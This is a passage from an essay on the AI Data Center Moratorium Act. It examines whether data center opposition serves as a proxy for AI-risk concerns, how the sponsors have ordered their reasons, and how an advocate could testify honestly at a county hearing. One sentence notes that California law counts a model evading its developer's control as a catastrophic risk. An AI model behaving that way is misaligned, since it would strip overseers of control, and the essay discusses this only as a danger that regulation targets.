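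The bill's condition on community consent is also vague. It doesn't define which communities are "affected" or who decides for them, and people in Box Elder County are fighting about those questions now. But the bill also doesn't limit communities' reasons for withholding consent. If Congress eventually gave communities this power without restricting the grounds, a county could refuse a campus because its residents were afraid of AI, and Owen would have much less reason to talk about fans instead.

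The bill also tries to stop companies from moving abroad. It would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for large-scale AI work to any country without laws comparable to the ones that would end the moratorium. Those laws cover much more than safety, so a country that tested frontier models strictly could still be denied the hardware because it subsidized data centers or had no rule on union labor. Much would depend on how the Commerce Department interpreted "comparable." Purser objects to this use of America's influence over chips, which she would rather use for agreements about AI safety.

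A less noticed part would require the Energy Department to publish quarterly reports on each data center's water use, energy use, noise and land deals. Residents now often have to guess at these, so the reports would help people like Walt whatever they think of AI.

The bill hasn't got far. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the day Sanders introduced it, and LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) listed no further action at the end of August. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, and it went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026). Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026), a commentary hostile to the bill, reported 20 cosponsors for the House version by November. Both versions expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

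### Which reason came first?

Sanders has given much the same reasons for a moratorium since late 2025, but in a different order each time.

| Date | Occasion | Order of his reasons |
|---|---|---|
| December 16, 2025 | Video | Billionaires are pushing AI; jobs; children's isolation |
| December 28, 2025 | Television interview | Electricity bills; jobs |
| February 23, 2026 | Statement on Denver's moratorium | Land, water and electricity; jobs; loss of human control |
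| March 25, 2026 | Announcement of the bill | Safety of humanity; workers' share of the gains; bills, communities and the environment |
| December 2, 2026 | Senate speech | Jobs; privacy, children and democracy; the future of the human race |

Tom's Hardware (2025) lists the three points in the first row, and Common Dreams gives a similar account. They don't include electricity bills or the loss of human control, although at least one AI-risk advocate who wrote about the video counted loss of control among Sanders's concerns. Less than two weeks later, Sanders began on *Face the Nation* with data centers "raising electric bills for people in the communities" (WCBM, 2025).

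Purser complained that Sanders left AI safety until last in the February statement. She took the order as a sign that ordinary opposition to local construction was really driving the moratorium. She pointed out that Denver had paused data centers over land use and electricity, so Sanders was wrong to treat the city's decision as support for an AI safety measure.

One of Purser's readers objected that she was quoting an old press release. The March announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), describes the bill in its first sentence as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity." The reader also thought that the export ban made the bill the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office was offering. In her reply, also in Asterisk, Purser accepted that the bill's findings begin with warnings about extinction.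 She said she had deliberately quoted the earlier statement because it showed which reasons Sanders chose to give the public. She added that the parts of the bill with legal force give just as much weight to labor and resources.

The reader was right about the March documents, but the February statement has an innocent explanation. Sanders was responding to news from Denver, so he naturally began with Denver's reasons. His office also said in the statement that environmental concerns "are not the only reasons" for a moratorium, and named the others. Purser's point about the conditions is stronger. Only the first of the three groups of conditions deals with catastrophe, and even there "the future of humanity" comes after working families, privacy and civil rights.

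The safety argument also tends to drop out when other people repeat the message. The Associated Press, in a report on the announcement carried as WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), began by saying that the pause would last until there were safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. The press release for the House version, Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), copied most of the Senate release's list of what AI products mustn't threaten, but replaced "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability." The original phrase is still in the bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Her office may have thought the new phrase would sound less strange, though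 the release also quotes her on the "existential harm" AI poses to society.

### Is a bundle of reasons still a proxy argument?

A proxy argument replaces the speaker's real reason. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez state their fear of extinction in the text of the bill, along with their other reasons, so anyone who reads it can see them all. The bill's conditions for ending the halt also show what would satisfy the sponsors. A voter who cares only about her electricity costs can see that the halt would continue after Congress had dealt with those costs. Owen's neighbors have no comparable document showing his reasons or what would satisfy him.

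This defense works only for people who see all of the bill's provisions. The Rachel Carson Council, an environmental group, asked its supporters to tell Congress that they favored the bill. Its appeal, *Tell Congress to Pause Reckless AI Data Center Expansion*, mentions power grids, utility bills, water and fossil fuels, but not extinction, jobs or chip exports. If the concerns it lists are its real reasons, the council isn't making a proxy argument. But some of its supporters probably asked Congress, without knowing it, to require federal approval of AI products. Times Republican reported that Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine likewise talked about energy costs, the grid, air and water at the November press conference where House Democrats called for the moratorium.

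A reader of Purser's essay defended the moratorium as coalition building, and some evidence suggests that allies do come to share the worry about AI. Food & Water Watch was the first national group to call for a national moratorium, and it did so on environmental grounds. By October 2026, its partner organization was also asking Democrats to support a ban on superintelligence, in Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*. Nobody can tell whether the bill caused this, because there had also been months of alarming news about AI. Allies can also support only the part of the bill they like, as the Rachel Carson Council did in its appeal.

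Bundling can also mislead in the other direction, when someone counts an ally's vote toward a cause the ally never considered. In his December speech, Sanders said that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to halt or limit data centers, as Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reported. He described the votes accurately, but he was asking for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, while many of those voters wanted a public hearing or a limit on electricity use. He called the result "an unmistakable message," according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026), but the message was clear only about data centers.

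Bundling conditions in one bill also gives more people a reason to vote against it. A Republican who supports government testing of frontier models may not accept a rule on union labor. Purser calls the list of conditions a "progressive policy grab bag" and thinks tying so many problems together makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. That prediction seems right for this bill, though a bill with no chance of passing can still change what people are willing to discuss.

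### Where the real reason counts

Sanders has since argued for limits on AI directly, without targeting data centers. His September bill with Representative Greg Casar, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The pause would apply to any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, Heffernan reports, and would cover training as well as release. It would therefore cover the period that the moratorium bill leaves out, and a company couldn't avoid it by moving to another county.

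Supporters of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act can argue about AI risk directly, without mentioning water. A researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the bill under their own names, and the engineer said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. But a law with an openly stated aim can still be hard to write. The sponsors' summary, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks." A lawyer could argue that companies already sell systems like that. Neither chamber had held a hearing or a vote on the bill by November.

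Congress is the only American legislature that could set rules for every developer in the country, and its members can act on AI risk without pretending to have another motive. Getting them to act is difficult. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

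In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Officials can then check those models for the dangers Denise has in mind, but the process is voluntary. Federal agencies can make binding rules only under powers Congress has given them. When an agency proposes one, it usually has to invite public comments and respond to the important ones, which gives Denise a better guarantee of an answer than she has at a planning hearing.

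State legislatures have more power to act on AI risk than counties do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers both of Denise's scenarios: expert-level help with a biological weapon, and a model that evades its developer's control. The law doesn't let California block a model or a building, but someone who wants the state to have that power can ask legislators for it directly. States can also pause construction, and Common Dreams notes that New York's governor has announced a one-year moratorium. State laws on AI itself face a federal threat, though, because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge those that restrict AI development or use, as WCBM reported.

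At the local level, the best place to talk about AI is a debate over a rezoning or a new ordinance, though council members can't require anyone to test a model. Even when the only pending decision is a permit, many councils let residents speak about almost anything during part of their regular meetings. Owen could use that time to ask for a resolution urging Congress to regulate frontier models. The resolution wouldn't be binding, but it would be an honest record of the council's view of AI. The AI-risk advocate who wanted to add a clause on untested models to a county data center ban could raise the same issue this way without inviting a lawsuit.

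Public letters have no rules of relevance. The people who called for a six-month pause in 2023 and those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 could say exactly what worried them. A letter can't compel anyone, and no leading company stopped training after the 2023 letter. But its signatories also asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies wouldn't pause voluntarily, and three years later Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez quoted that request in the findings of their bill.

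### What Owen could say

Some people who fear AI will still want to speak at the county hearing, because that is where the campus is. Owen could say this in under two minutes:

> My name is Owen, and I work for a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. I don't live in this county. I came because this campus would train AI models, and I think models like these could one day kill a very large number of people. If your attorney says you can't consider that tonight, please set it aside. You can consider the noise. The developer's own study predicts 58 decibels at the nearest house, and your code allows 50. I'm not an acoustic engineer and have only read the study, so please have someone independent check it before you vote. If the developer gets the noise under the limit, I'll say so and stop raising it, but I'll still oppose the campus. I would drop my opposition if federal law required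 outside experts to test these models for catastrophic dangers, during training and before release, but the county can't pass that law. The people who live here may be happy with quieter fans. If they want to make that deal, I don't speak for them and I won't get in their way.

After the first paragraph, nobody will mistake him for a neighbor who can't sleep, which was the misunderstanding that made his earlier testimony questionable. That paragraph takes him about 20 seconds to say. In the second, he vouches only for what he has read. He doesn't say that the hum will ruin anyone's health, or that it bothers him.

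Speakers usually leave out the third paragraph, which matters most if people start to bargain. From it, the developer learns that a sound barrier won't end Owen's opposition, and Walt learns that Owen won't wreck his deal. Owen has to mean the promise, because people will rely on it.

He would change some of this for a different hearing. If the board is voting on a rezoning, he can drop the sentence about the attorney and ask the members to weigh the danger themselves. If the study predicts 45 decibels, he has no noise complaint to make, and he should either talk about AI or not speak.

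### What candor costs

The chair may rule Owen's first paragraph irrelevant, which would be reasonable at a permit hearing, and the interruption could take up the time he needs for the sound study. He can guard against this by submitting the noise figures in writing beforehand. He could also begin with the noise and mention AI at the end, but he might run out of time before he gets to it, and listeners who hear it last may feel that he was hiding it.

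An opponent who argues openly about AI risk may also lose his audience. Messages about extinction came last when Trippenbach and colleagues tested them, and politicians have behaved as if they knew this. In August 2026, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) described likely presidential candidates avoiding the issue. But the fear is less eccentric than it used to be. In a Politico poll reported by Giella, about two thirds of Americans said there is at least a "moderate" risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. By late September, several possible candidates were hurrying to publish plans for regulating AI, the Los Angeles Times reported, although regulation is much safer to endorse than a pause.

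People can tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity and still dismiss a stranger who raises it during a discussion of setbacks. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens at hearings, or whether one sentence disclosing a worry about AI makes listeners discount the noise figures that follow. Owen should probably expect to lose some credibility.

Owen's openness could also hurt Walt's case. Walt has spent months persuading the board that his complaint is about noise, and a developer would readily describe the opposition as outsiders who are afraid of robots. Owen should talk to him before the hearing. If Walt would rather he didn't speak, Owen could give him the study to present, as long as Walt knows who Owen works for and doesn't hide where he got it.

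The risk to the legal record is small if the board has a good noise study. Owen's request that members set AI aside if they have to should help a little, since it gives them an easy way to show they based a permit decision on noise. If nobody has a good study, Owen would do more for Walt by openly helping to pay for one than by giving a speech.

Owen will sometimes lose a vote by disclosing his worry about AI risk when he would have won by staying silent. He can fairly resent that if the noise really does exceed the limit. But if the members would have refused the campus only because they took him for a worried neighbor, he would have won by deceiving them.
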